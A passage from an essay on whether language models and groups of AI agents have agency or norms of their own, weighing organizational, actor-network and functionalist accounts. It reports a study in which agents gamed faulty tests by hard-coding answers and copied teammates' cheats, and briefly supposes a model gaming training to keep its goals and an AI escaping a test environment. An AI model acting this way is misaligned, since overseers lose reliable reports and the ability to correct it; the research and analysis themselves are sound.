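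Scores used in training also change the model, which raises the separate question of whether a trained model could acquire norms of its own. The check alone does not give it such norms, because an invalid proof does not damage the system that produced it. The proof affects that system only because people have arranged for the checker's result to matter.

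## A chatbot's language model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, a program that developers train to continue text. Like the laboratory's face formula, it gets its standards of right and wrong output from people. But it can hold a conversation, write software and, with suitable programs around it, work for hours on a single instruction, so it is a better candidate than the formula to be an agent with norms of its own.

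Xabier Barandiaran, who helped write the three-part definition of agency that an abandoned spider's web does not meet, has since applied it to chatbots. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) focuses mainly on GPT-3 because OpenAI's release of that model in 2020 was a turning point and later models largely build on the same design. The paper also describes the people, texts and machines behind a model's answers, so it is useful for both theories.

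### What it takes to produce an answer

Suppose a user types "Elephants don't play". The program splits this prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers. The lists go through 96 rounds of calculation, which relate the tokens to one another. These calculations use about 175 billion stored numbers called *weights* and produce a probability for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The program draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

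A likely continuation is "chess". Barandiaran and Almendros trace this to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's well-known 1990 paper, "Elephants don't play chess". OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. The training program had the model predict the next token, then changed every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Texts that mention Brooks's title presumably affected the weights. If the answer would have been different without the title, the title is an actant by Latour's test.

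An actor-network observer would add many more actants. The training text came to about 200 billion words, which would take a person about 5,700 years to read at 200 words a minute, eight hours a day. Barandiaran and Almendros, who use the same rate, put it at more than 500 years. Raters scored the trained model's answers, and engineers adjusted the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Other workers, many of them badly paid, cleaned up the data and helped keep the output within bounds. Factories made the chips, power stations supply the electricity, and technicians keep the machines running. The user also chose those three words.

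All of these make a detectable difference. Electricity is close to what Latour calls an intermediary, since any steady supply gives the same range of answers, but the raters are mediators, because people with other tastes would have produced a different chatbot.

Several writers have described language models this way. *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (2025) shifts attention from the individual user to a hidden network of workers, technology companies, and environmental and technical agents, with different kinds of agency. In *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, Carrigan (2023) replies to the philosopher Luciano Floridi that agency is spread through the whole system and does not exist independently "in" ChatGPT.

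Such descriptions can help assign responsibility. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) point out that companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, because people may then blame an opaque neural network instead of its developers. A list that includes the engineers and owners makes it harder to shift blame this way. But Timaite and Castelle also hold that agency emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer, and that it can't be located in an individual. A company's motive for calling a model an agent does not establish this view of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that social convention can settle what a system is. They seem right, since nobody's opinion affects whether a spider makes its own silk.

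Other writers treat language models as infrastructure. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, argues that search engines, recommender systems and language models select and order information before people consciously think about it, and that people notice this only when the service breaks down. Riva proposes letting people get used to an AI system and then taking it away. This would turn Law's observation about the broken television into an experiment, and could measure how much a model affects its users' thinking.

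Riva's use of actor-network theory is less careful. He cites generalized symmetry to show that AI systems are active participants, not just tools. But generalized symmetry is only Callon's rule that an observer should use one vocabulary, and it establishes nothing about AI. Riva then breaks the rule by contrasting AI systems, which "have agency", with physical infrastructure that passively transports matter or energy. By Latour's test, a water pipe is as much an actant as a chatbot, so Riva needs some other theory to explain the contrast.

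Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call language models social actors in a functional sense, meaning that the models' outputs influence what people do. They add that this implies neither consciousness nor moral agency. Their main worry is a feedback loop in which people who take advice from models behave differently, and developers train later models on records of that behaviour. Researchers have already found vocabulary typical of language models in academic writing and podcasts. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that nobody yet knows how often people let a model make important decisions for them. If the loop exists, it also matters to the organizational account, because it looks at first like a system that helps to produce itself.

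### Barandiaran and Almendros on the three conditions

On *individuality*, Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what in ChatGPT would be sustaining itself and distinguishing itself from its surroundings. It could be the text being processed, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware. But the operations transform any text they receive, and the hardware works the same way whatever it calculates. The model as a whole exists because people built it and maintain it.

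As in the 2009 definition, an agent need not be alive. A person's habits can form a self-sustaining network with its own norms, because exercising a habit strengthens it. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a philosopher who struggles to write a paper correctly because being a philosopher matters to him. By contrast, using a language model's apparent habits, such as favourite phrases, does not help maintain them, because answering questions does not change the model's weights.

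The condition of *normativity* requires an agent to have norms of its own, which come from the risk that it will fall apart if it does the wrong thing. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT runs no such risk, and that people supplied the measure of error used to train it. A false answer does the model no more damage than an invalid proof does. Only its users or the company have reason to mind, so the chatbot's function is one that people ascribe to it.

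Evolution arguably supplied a bacterium's standards from outside, much as training supplied the model's, but an organizational theorist would say that a standard's origin does not determine whether it is a thing's own. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will die, regardless of its evolutionary history, while a model that keeps giving false answers stays intact until somebody decides to change it. A selected-effect theorist might disagree and treat training as a kind of selection, which could give parts of the model functions of their own.

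As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never notices its mistakes unless somebody prompts it to look. This claim about what models can do is out of date. In their survey of training methods, they mention models trained to plan and to evaluate their own reasoning, and by late 2026 such checking is routine. But their main argument does not depend on this evidence, because a model that corrects its own arithmetic is still applying a standard that people trained into it.

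The condition of *interactional asymmetry* requires an agent to be the active source of its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros think the model fails this condition only in part. GPT-3 does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no memory of the exchange afterwards. They compare it to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. But each token the model produces becomes part of the text it processes next, and engineers can add lasting notes, planning routines and tools such as a web browser. They grant that these additions make the model more of a source of its own behaviour.

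A 2025 revision of the paper still held that it was too early to say whether such systems could operate even *as if* they were agents, because the systems scored far below people on tests of agents. These systems have improved a great deal since then, and can now work through a long programming task by running their own code and changing it when a test fails.

A system that does this chooses what to try next and so changes what it will encounter, which is roughly what the asymmetry condition requires. This weakens the case against language models on that condition. But a working door-closer also comes close to meeting it, and better performance does not help a system meet the other two conditions.

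### An automaton that can hold a conversation

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a library that talks and an *interlocutor automaton*, a machine that can take part in conversation and mediates between people and the written knowledge it was trained on. They also reject the view that it is only a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability.

An automaton carries out *operations*, sequences of events that somebody can interpret as leading to an end state, whereas an agent performs *actions*, which it defines itself. Barandiaran and Almendros use *task* for something that either can do, such as summarizing an article. A model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because it comes from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and later training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. Users also contribute by treating the output as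 one side of a dialogue. The conversation can then be a real experience for the user, even though the model is not an agent.

This account shares something with actor-network theory, since Barandiaran and Almendros write that "No LLM is an island" and hold that the workers, writers and natural resources behind a model are part of what makes it what it is. But their reason for denying that the model is an agent is that it plays no part in producing or sustaining itself. Its dependence on others would be a bad reason, because organisms depend on others too.

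### Jaeger on algorithms and organisms

The biologist Johannes Jaeger reaches a similar conclusion but makes much larger claims. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he contrasts organisms with algorithms in three respects.

- *Self-production.* Organisms make themselves, which Jaeger explains by means of organizational closure. Algorithms get their instructions and targets from people.
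- *Embodiment.* In a cell, the DNA specifies the enzymes that read the DNA, so the code and the machinery produce each other. Engineers design computers to keep software as separate from hardware as possible.
- *Large and small worlds.* Organisms live in a *large world*, where most problems have no clear definition. An algorithm exists in a *small world* of formatted data and given targets.

Jaeger inferred from these differences that algorithms could not set their own goals, use common sense or deal with ambiguous problems, and he saw no realistic prospect of that changing. He accepted that they outperform people at games and at long mathematical proofs.

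The forecasts about common sense and ambiguity have not held up well. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed several tests of common sense, including some that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. They also point out that people can give these models goals in ordinary language, whose meaning depends on context, instead of in a strict programming language. Jaeger could reply that passing such a test is not the same as having common sense, and that somebody still defined the right answers. But if a small world can include everyday requests in ordinary language, knowing that an algorithm's world is small is not enough to predict what the algorithm will be unable to do.

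Jaeger's mistake seems to be in how he connects agency with competence. He argues that a system without a drive to stay alive can't set its own goals, and that without this ability it can't have general intelligence. Systems with no need to keep themselves alive have since become good at several things on his list. Their success counts against the connection, but not against his claim that algorithms do not produce or maintain themselves.

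Jaeger also writes that an algorithm either acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all. If an AI system broke out of a test environment and neither its makers nor its users wanted it to, that would be a problem for this claim. But it would not follow that the system was acting on its own behalf, in the sense of doing something that keeps it in existence, because breaking out does not by itself maintain the model.

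### Floridi on agency without intelligence

Floridi agrees that AI systems lack life, understanding and purposes of their own, but he counts them as agents. He considers a system an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without direct outside control, and can adapt. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that he proposed the terms *Artificial Agency* and *Artificial Social Agency* that year for a type of agency that differs from biological purposefulness, mechanical determinism and human intention.

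On this view, agency comes in several forms, and whether something is an agent does not depend on what it is made of. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) takes a similar approach and counts corporations and states among non-human agents. It places Floridi at one end of a range of views and theorists who ground agency in the organization of living things at the other. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, he thinks AI has separated successful agency from intelligence and that this separation matters for design and regulation.

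Part of Floridi's case is also out of date. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) includes a language model's foolish answer to a question about the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Current models have no trouble with such riddles. Floridi can reply that solving a puzzle is different from understanding it, as he discussed in a conversation in Public Seminar (2025). But if solving puzzles is no evidence of understanding, the earlier model's failure was probably only weak evidence that it didn't understand.

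Barandiaran and Almendros object that Floridi's definition is too broad because it does not separate actions from events. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being pushed toward it by the wind is only something that happens to a person. They would reverse his phrase and call language models collective intelligence without agency. They also think calling the models agents misplaces human responsibility.

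Much of this dispute is about the word *agent*. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models with the right additions may already be autonomous agents, if the term means only an automatic system that efficiently completes a series of tasks. Gardner and Baulin (2025) suggest using *agentic* for systems such as those built on language models, and *agential* for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, which so far are all biological. The larger disagreement is over whether an agent must have something at stake. Floridi denies that it must, but he does not claim that a chatbot has anything at stake. His account therefore gives the chatbot no intrinsic function, even if we accept that it is an agent.

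### What the model's activity helps to maintain

The closure test used for the village pump also applies to a chatbot. The weights are clearly a constraint, since they channel every calculation and are unchanged afterwards. The table lists the main constraints behind an answer and what the model's own activity does for each.

| Constraint | What produces or renews it | What the model's activity contributes |
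|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training; staff who copy the files | Nothing during use; trial answers during training |
| Conversation and saved notes | User and model | Much of the text |
| Chips and power supply | Factories, power stations, technicians | Income, by way of customers and the company |
| Software for training and running models | Engineers and language models | Code |
| Standards for good answers | Developers, raters, other models | Answers to rate; sometimes ratings of other answers |
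| Training text for later models | Writers, websites, language models | New text, and changes in how people write |

Stored weights persist without any activity by the model. Jaeger points out that a cell must constantly do physical work to keep its constraints in place, whereas people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting its performance. A bacterial spore can also survive for years while doing almost nothing, but once active it must renew its parts or die. A running model wears out chips and does nothing directly to replace them. Storage disks fail too, so people or their backup software have to copy the weights before that happens.

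Income from use helps pay for new chips and electricity, but only through customers, managers and suppliers. The requirement of direct dependence excludes such long loops, as it did for the door-closer and next year's research budget. The company can also spend the money on a different model and retire the one whose use brought it in. Similarly, the feedback loop that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe affects what later models learn, but does not maintain the model that gave the advice.

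Saved notes are a harder case. Suppose an AI agent keeps a plan and a summary of its progress, and regularly uses each to rewrite the other. Each note then channels the process that produces the next version of the other, so the pair seems to meet the 2015 definition of organizational closure. Both notes also depend on the model's weights, but under that definition a closed set can depend on things outside it. Still, few people would conclude that the plan has an intrinsic function. Montévil and Mossio introduced dependence because constraints wear out, whereas the notes only go out of date, judged by the task that somebody gave the agent.

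A model's activity can affect its own weights during training. For instance, a model might give the answers that raters reward so that training leaves its current goals unchanged. If this worked, its activity would help preserve a constraint on its own later operation. But the activity would be preserving one particular set of goals, and the model would run just as well with a different set.

In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This changes the entry for software. When engineers wrote the code, a model's activity contributed to it mainly through income. Now the model writes much of it, and some of that code may go into training the next model. In that case, the weights and the software would help to produce each other.

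This comes closer to organizational closure than anything in the Zimbabwean village. If the engineers review and change Claude's code, another process comes between the weights and the finished software, so the dependence is indirect. If they accept the code unchanged, the software depends directly on the weights, and the two could form a closed set under a literal reading of the definition.

The new weights would belong to a different version of the model, but that alone doesn't break the loop, since a cell also replaces its enzymes with new molecules. But a cell has to replace its enzymes because they decay. Anthropic's existing weights and code would still work if nobody replaced them, and the company trains a new model because it wants a better one. Claude therefore remains a human-maintained machine, although it now writes much of the software.

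## Groups of AI agents

Companies increasingly run language models in groups where one agent plans a job, others do parts of it and another checks the results. The most developed recent attempt to describe such groups with actor-network theory is *A Criminology of Machines*, which Gian Maria Campedelli of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy published in November 2025. Campedelli thinks criminologists have treated AI too narrowly, as a tool for forecasting or committing crime. He wants them to study what happens when AI agents interact.

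Some of Campedelli's examples predate generative AI. Pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high together, and automated trading programs contributed to a brief stock market crash in 2010. He takes the pricing case as evidence that AI agents can break the law without any person explicitly intending it.

### A sociology of machines

The sociologist Steve Woolgar had called for something similar forty years earlier, in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985). He looked at how people discussed the AI of the time, including expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. He suggested that sociologists could use AI to reassess their assumption that human behaviour is distinctively social. Vinkhuyzen and Whalen, who studied service technicians and an expert system, quote his later remark that debates about machines are "the reverse side of the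 coin" to debates about human capacities.

Campedelli finds two projects in Woolgar's paper. One is to study the people who build AI, as Jaton did in the image-processing laboratory. The other, which scholars have developed much less, is to study intelligent machines as part of society. Campedelli thinks the second project is now practical, because researchers can set up a group of agents and watch what it does. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) proposes a new field to study the patterns that agents produce through repeated interaction. Both proposals go further than Woolgar's suggestion, because one can question whether only humans are social without concluding that machines are.

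From actor-network theory, Campedelli takes generalized symmetry, translation and the idea that things alter the intentions people act on through them. He concludes that harm from interacting agents is a function of "the entire socio-technical network", and not just of what people programmed or intended. He then divides AI agency into three layers:

- *Computational agency* is an agent's internal capacity to make decisions, carry out plans and learn without continuous human instruction.
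- *Social agency* is its capacity to affect its surroundings and change relationships. It requires no consciousness or intention.
- *Legal agency* is its potential status as a subject of rights and duties. No AI system is a legal person at present, but Campedelli expects a "liability gap" as agents become more autonomous, because it gets harder to trace a harm back to a user, owner or programmer.

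He also distinguishes two ways a group of agents can do harm. People may build the agents to commit crimes, in which case he calls human responsibility direct. Or each agent may behave acceptably while the group produces a result nobody planned, in which case he calls human responsibility indirect or diffuse.

### The people behind the agents

Campedelli grants in a footnote that institutions also exercise agency, but he excludes them from his argument because people establish and maintain them, so one can roughly think of them as collectives of humans.

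People also set up and maintain AI agents. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, released in November 2025. An OpenClaw agent gets its name, tone, principles and regular tasks from a set of text files, some of which it fills in during its first conversation with its user. It relies on an outside language model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Many of these agents post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Matt Schlicht programmed Moltbook, and it had about 2.85 million registered agents in early March 2026. Excluding a bank because people set it up and maintain it would mean excluding every agent on Moltbook too.

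Campedelli could instead rely on his other reason, that he wants to study individual entities distinct from humans, and an institution is not one. But this departs from the theory he started with, since Law held that every actor is also a network. An OpenClaw agent fits Law's view well. Its owner can keep the files and switch to another company's model, or keep the model and rewrite the files, and it is unclear which change would leave it the same individual.

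Campedelli's claim that interaction between machines involves no biological entity is also hard to combine with actor-network theory. An observer who followed the chain from a Moltbook post would soon reach the user who set up the agent, the company that trained the model and the programmer of the site. Campedelli has to include these people if harm comes from the *entire* network.

A later paper makes his starting point clearer. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, describe a group of agents with a simple model. Agent *i* has an internal state h, which it updates from what it observes, e, and from what it receives from the other agents, d:

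hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))

Each agent's input depends on the states of all the agents at the previous step, so the agents all influence one another. But each agent has its own way of responding, f, before any exchange. Ferrarotti and colleagues connect this to a long debate among psychologists about whether character or situation explains what a person does, and they want to study both.

This is a sensible way to study language models, because training gives a model knowledge and habits before it interacts with another agent. But it is closer to social psychology than to actor-network theory, and it resembles the picture of separate points joined by lines that Ingold criticized and Latour disowned. Campedelli does take from Latour the methodological rule that an observer should not leave machines out of an account of society, and his case for studying groups of agents requires only that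 rule.

### How cheating spread through a shared record

The best experimental evidence on how agents affect one another comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents. Each model session that submitted work counts as one agent, but a session with several rounds counts once for each round.

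Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so any correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem. It could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer only for that test's input.

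When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where each could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it did not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

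In later experiments, Vaid planted the record and changed one feature at a time. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. Cheating still spread when the cheat was rejected from the start. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This is weaker evidence of causation than the planted records, because Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second of the two programming problems in these networks.

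### What the experiments imply about networks

The planted records are close to an ideal version of Latour's test for an actant. The agents' conduct changed when the record changed, while the model and the rule against cheating stayed the same. Adding a single sentence could also make a difference. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not told this. Campedelli is therefore right that one cannot predict what a group of agents will do by testing each agent alone.

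But relations within the group do not explain everything. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. It saw the same kind of record as the other models, so the difference must lie in the model, and Vaid thinks training may partly explain it. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the exact percentages probably describe that model better than agents in general.

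An actor-network theorist could fairly add the people who trained Claude to the network, but would then have to distinguish influences that last from influences that don't. The rate of cheating on a new problem later in the same conversation was 70 per cent for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 per cent compared with 32 per cent. The teammate's influence mostly disappeared with the conversation, whereas training had changed the model's weights, which every later session uses.

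### Whose standard the cheats violated

Vaid writes that the automated check "provided the group norm". In social psychology, a *descriptive norm* is what people in a group see the others do, and many of Vaid's agents behaved as if they were following one. Some said they copied because earlier cheats had been accepted. Vaid also considers the simpler explanation that agents found a method that worked in the record. This would help explain why so many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

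Even if the agents were following such a norm, it would not be a standard by which the network itself could work or fail. The people who designed the problems supplied the faulty test, and Vaid supplied the labels and the rule against cheating. The network would have gone on to the next round just as smoothly if every agent had cheated as if none had. Campedelli similarly defines deviance as a departure from safety protocols, ethical guidelines or what users expect, all of which are standards that people set.

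The cheating helped to perpetuate itself. Each cheat made further cheats more likely in the next round, and those became examples for other agents. But like the cycle in Garson's example of panic disorder, it kept going without making the parts it ran on. The agents' code did not produce or repair the model's weights, the servers or the software that started each round. If Vaid had stopped that software, the cheating would have ended along with the honest work.

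Vaid also chose the network's boundary, deciding that a network had 256 places and which agents could see one another's code. An actor-network observer could extend the boundary to include Vaid and the companies that ran the models. An organizational theorist would find no self-maintaining loop that could determine where the boundary lies. Even the number of individuals is debatable, since all the agents in these networks were sessions of the same model.

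Campedelli describes another loop. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and he argues that groups of agents could drift away from human behaviour into a "self-referential regime". The research he draws on concerns *model collapse*, in which models get worse over successive generations because they learn from one another's output, and developers have to add fresh human text to stop the decline. This loop somewhat resembles organizational closure because the models affect one another, but it falls short because they do not keep one another in working order.

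### Finding causes and assigning blame

If a whole network causes harm, it may seem that nobody in particular is responsible. Campedelli defends the network view as a way of finding causes. He thinks criminologists need it to explain crimes that no individual planned, and that looking only for human intent would miss how such crimes come about. *The Rise of Machine Criminology* also proposes shifting attention from who is liable for an AI system's conduct to what caused it.

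Vaid's results support this defence. The cheating had several causes, including a faulty test, a sentence about acceptance, an automatic label and a model that tended to copy its teammates. Somebody who looked only for the offending agent might have only rejected its code, which was not enough. Knowing the other causes led Vaid to recommend that a system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before then. After an honest agent's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

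Critics worry that a long list of causes will help designers and owners escape blame. This worry was part of Timaite and Castelle's warning about companies that present their models as agents. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) makes a related case against treating groups of agents like human teams. Liu does not discuss actor-network theory, but the argument applies to any account that gives agents a share of the responsibility.

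According to Liu, employment, trust and moral accountability help hold a human organization together, whereas prompts, stored memory, automatic checks and permissions hold a group of agents together. An agent acting as a reviewer does not belong to a profession or feel responsible for its mistakes, and its owner can easily copy or reset it. If a law firm uses agents to review contracts, its lawyers therefore remain accountable for the advice, and engineers remain accountable for software they deploy, even if agents wrote it.

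Liu mostly assumes this about accountability rather than proving it. The main simulation compares the efficiency of seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 artificial tasks, and doesn't test who should answer for the results. Still, the assumption is reasonable. Blame can change what a law firm does because the firm has clients and a reputation to lose, but resetting an agent takes away nothing it needs to keep itself going.

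Campedelli does not want owners to escape blame, and he calls for new legal frameworks to close the liability gap. But his step from social agency to legal agency is a problem, because an agent has social agency if it has effects on others, and having effects does not create duties. The faulty test made a difference to the cheating, but nobody could hold it to account as they could a manager who kept using the test after learning that it was faulty.

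The defender and the critic can both be right once these two things are separated. A network description can identify everything that contributed to a harm, but deciding who could have foreseen and prevented it requires a further judgement. Better knowledge of causes often increases the responsibility of designers and owners. A company whose managers have read Vaid's paper can foresee what may happen if its agents share a record of accepted work, so it has less excuse for calling the result unplanned. Campedelli's table lists "structural features" of the system among the causes of unplanned harm, but somebody usually chose those features.

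Tracing a harm is still a practical problem, and Ferrarotti and colleagues admit that responsibility becomes harder to trace as it spreads across connected agents. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) points out that the standard documents developers publish about a single model do not address this, and it reviews methods that might. One method records where each piece of a model's output came from. Such records would be useful to both sides because they show how a mistake spread between agents and who set up the agent that made it.

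### A design that uses a different theory

People who design rules for groups of AI agents have to say what the group needs, and actor-network theory gives them little help with that. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, considered the theory for this purpose and rejected it. Ruan accepts that AI agents are the kind of nonhuman actant that the theory can accommodate, but objects that it describes how networks come together and resists general categories of institution, so it can't specify "which governance functions must be present".

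Ruan turned instead to the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable society has to do four things: secure resources, set and pursue shared goals, coordinate its members, and preserve its core values. Ruan divided each of these into four, giving sixteen institutions that a society of agents should have, including courts, systems of quality control and bodies that pass on values. A further division gave 64 functions. Ruan found at most 12 of them in the network of OpenClaw agents and the services around it, and only one of the 16 functions that concern preserving values.

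This is a fair reason for passing over actor-network theory, and Latour himself admitted that the theory is bad at distinguishing kinds of connection. Ruan also rejected the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of society, which builds on autopoiesis, because it does not make agents accountable to the people they act for. A theory of self-producing systems describes what a system needs to continue, but Ruan also wants agents to serve human purposes.

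That aim also affects what "function" means in the design. Parsons's claim that a viable society must do certain things resembles the claim that a body must circulate its blood. However, OpenClaw agents were still running with at least 52 of the 64 functions missing, whereas a body soon dies without circulation. Ruan allows that an ecosystem may get by with few institutions early on, and calls the list a design specification, not a prediction of how agents will behave. Some of the institutions are there to keep people in control, and a group of agents might well last longer without those institutions.

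Future experiments could test which of these institutions a group of agents needs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another design based on Parsons, acknowledges that nobody has tested its predictions and proposes simulations that weaken or remove one institution at a time. The researchers would first have to decide what counts as failure. If a group without a value-preserving institution kept running and trading but ignored its users' wishes, it would have failed by the users' standard. To show that the institution had a function for the group itself, the researchers would have to find that the agents could no longer keep one another going without it. At present, people keep the agents going by running the servers and supplying the models.
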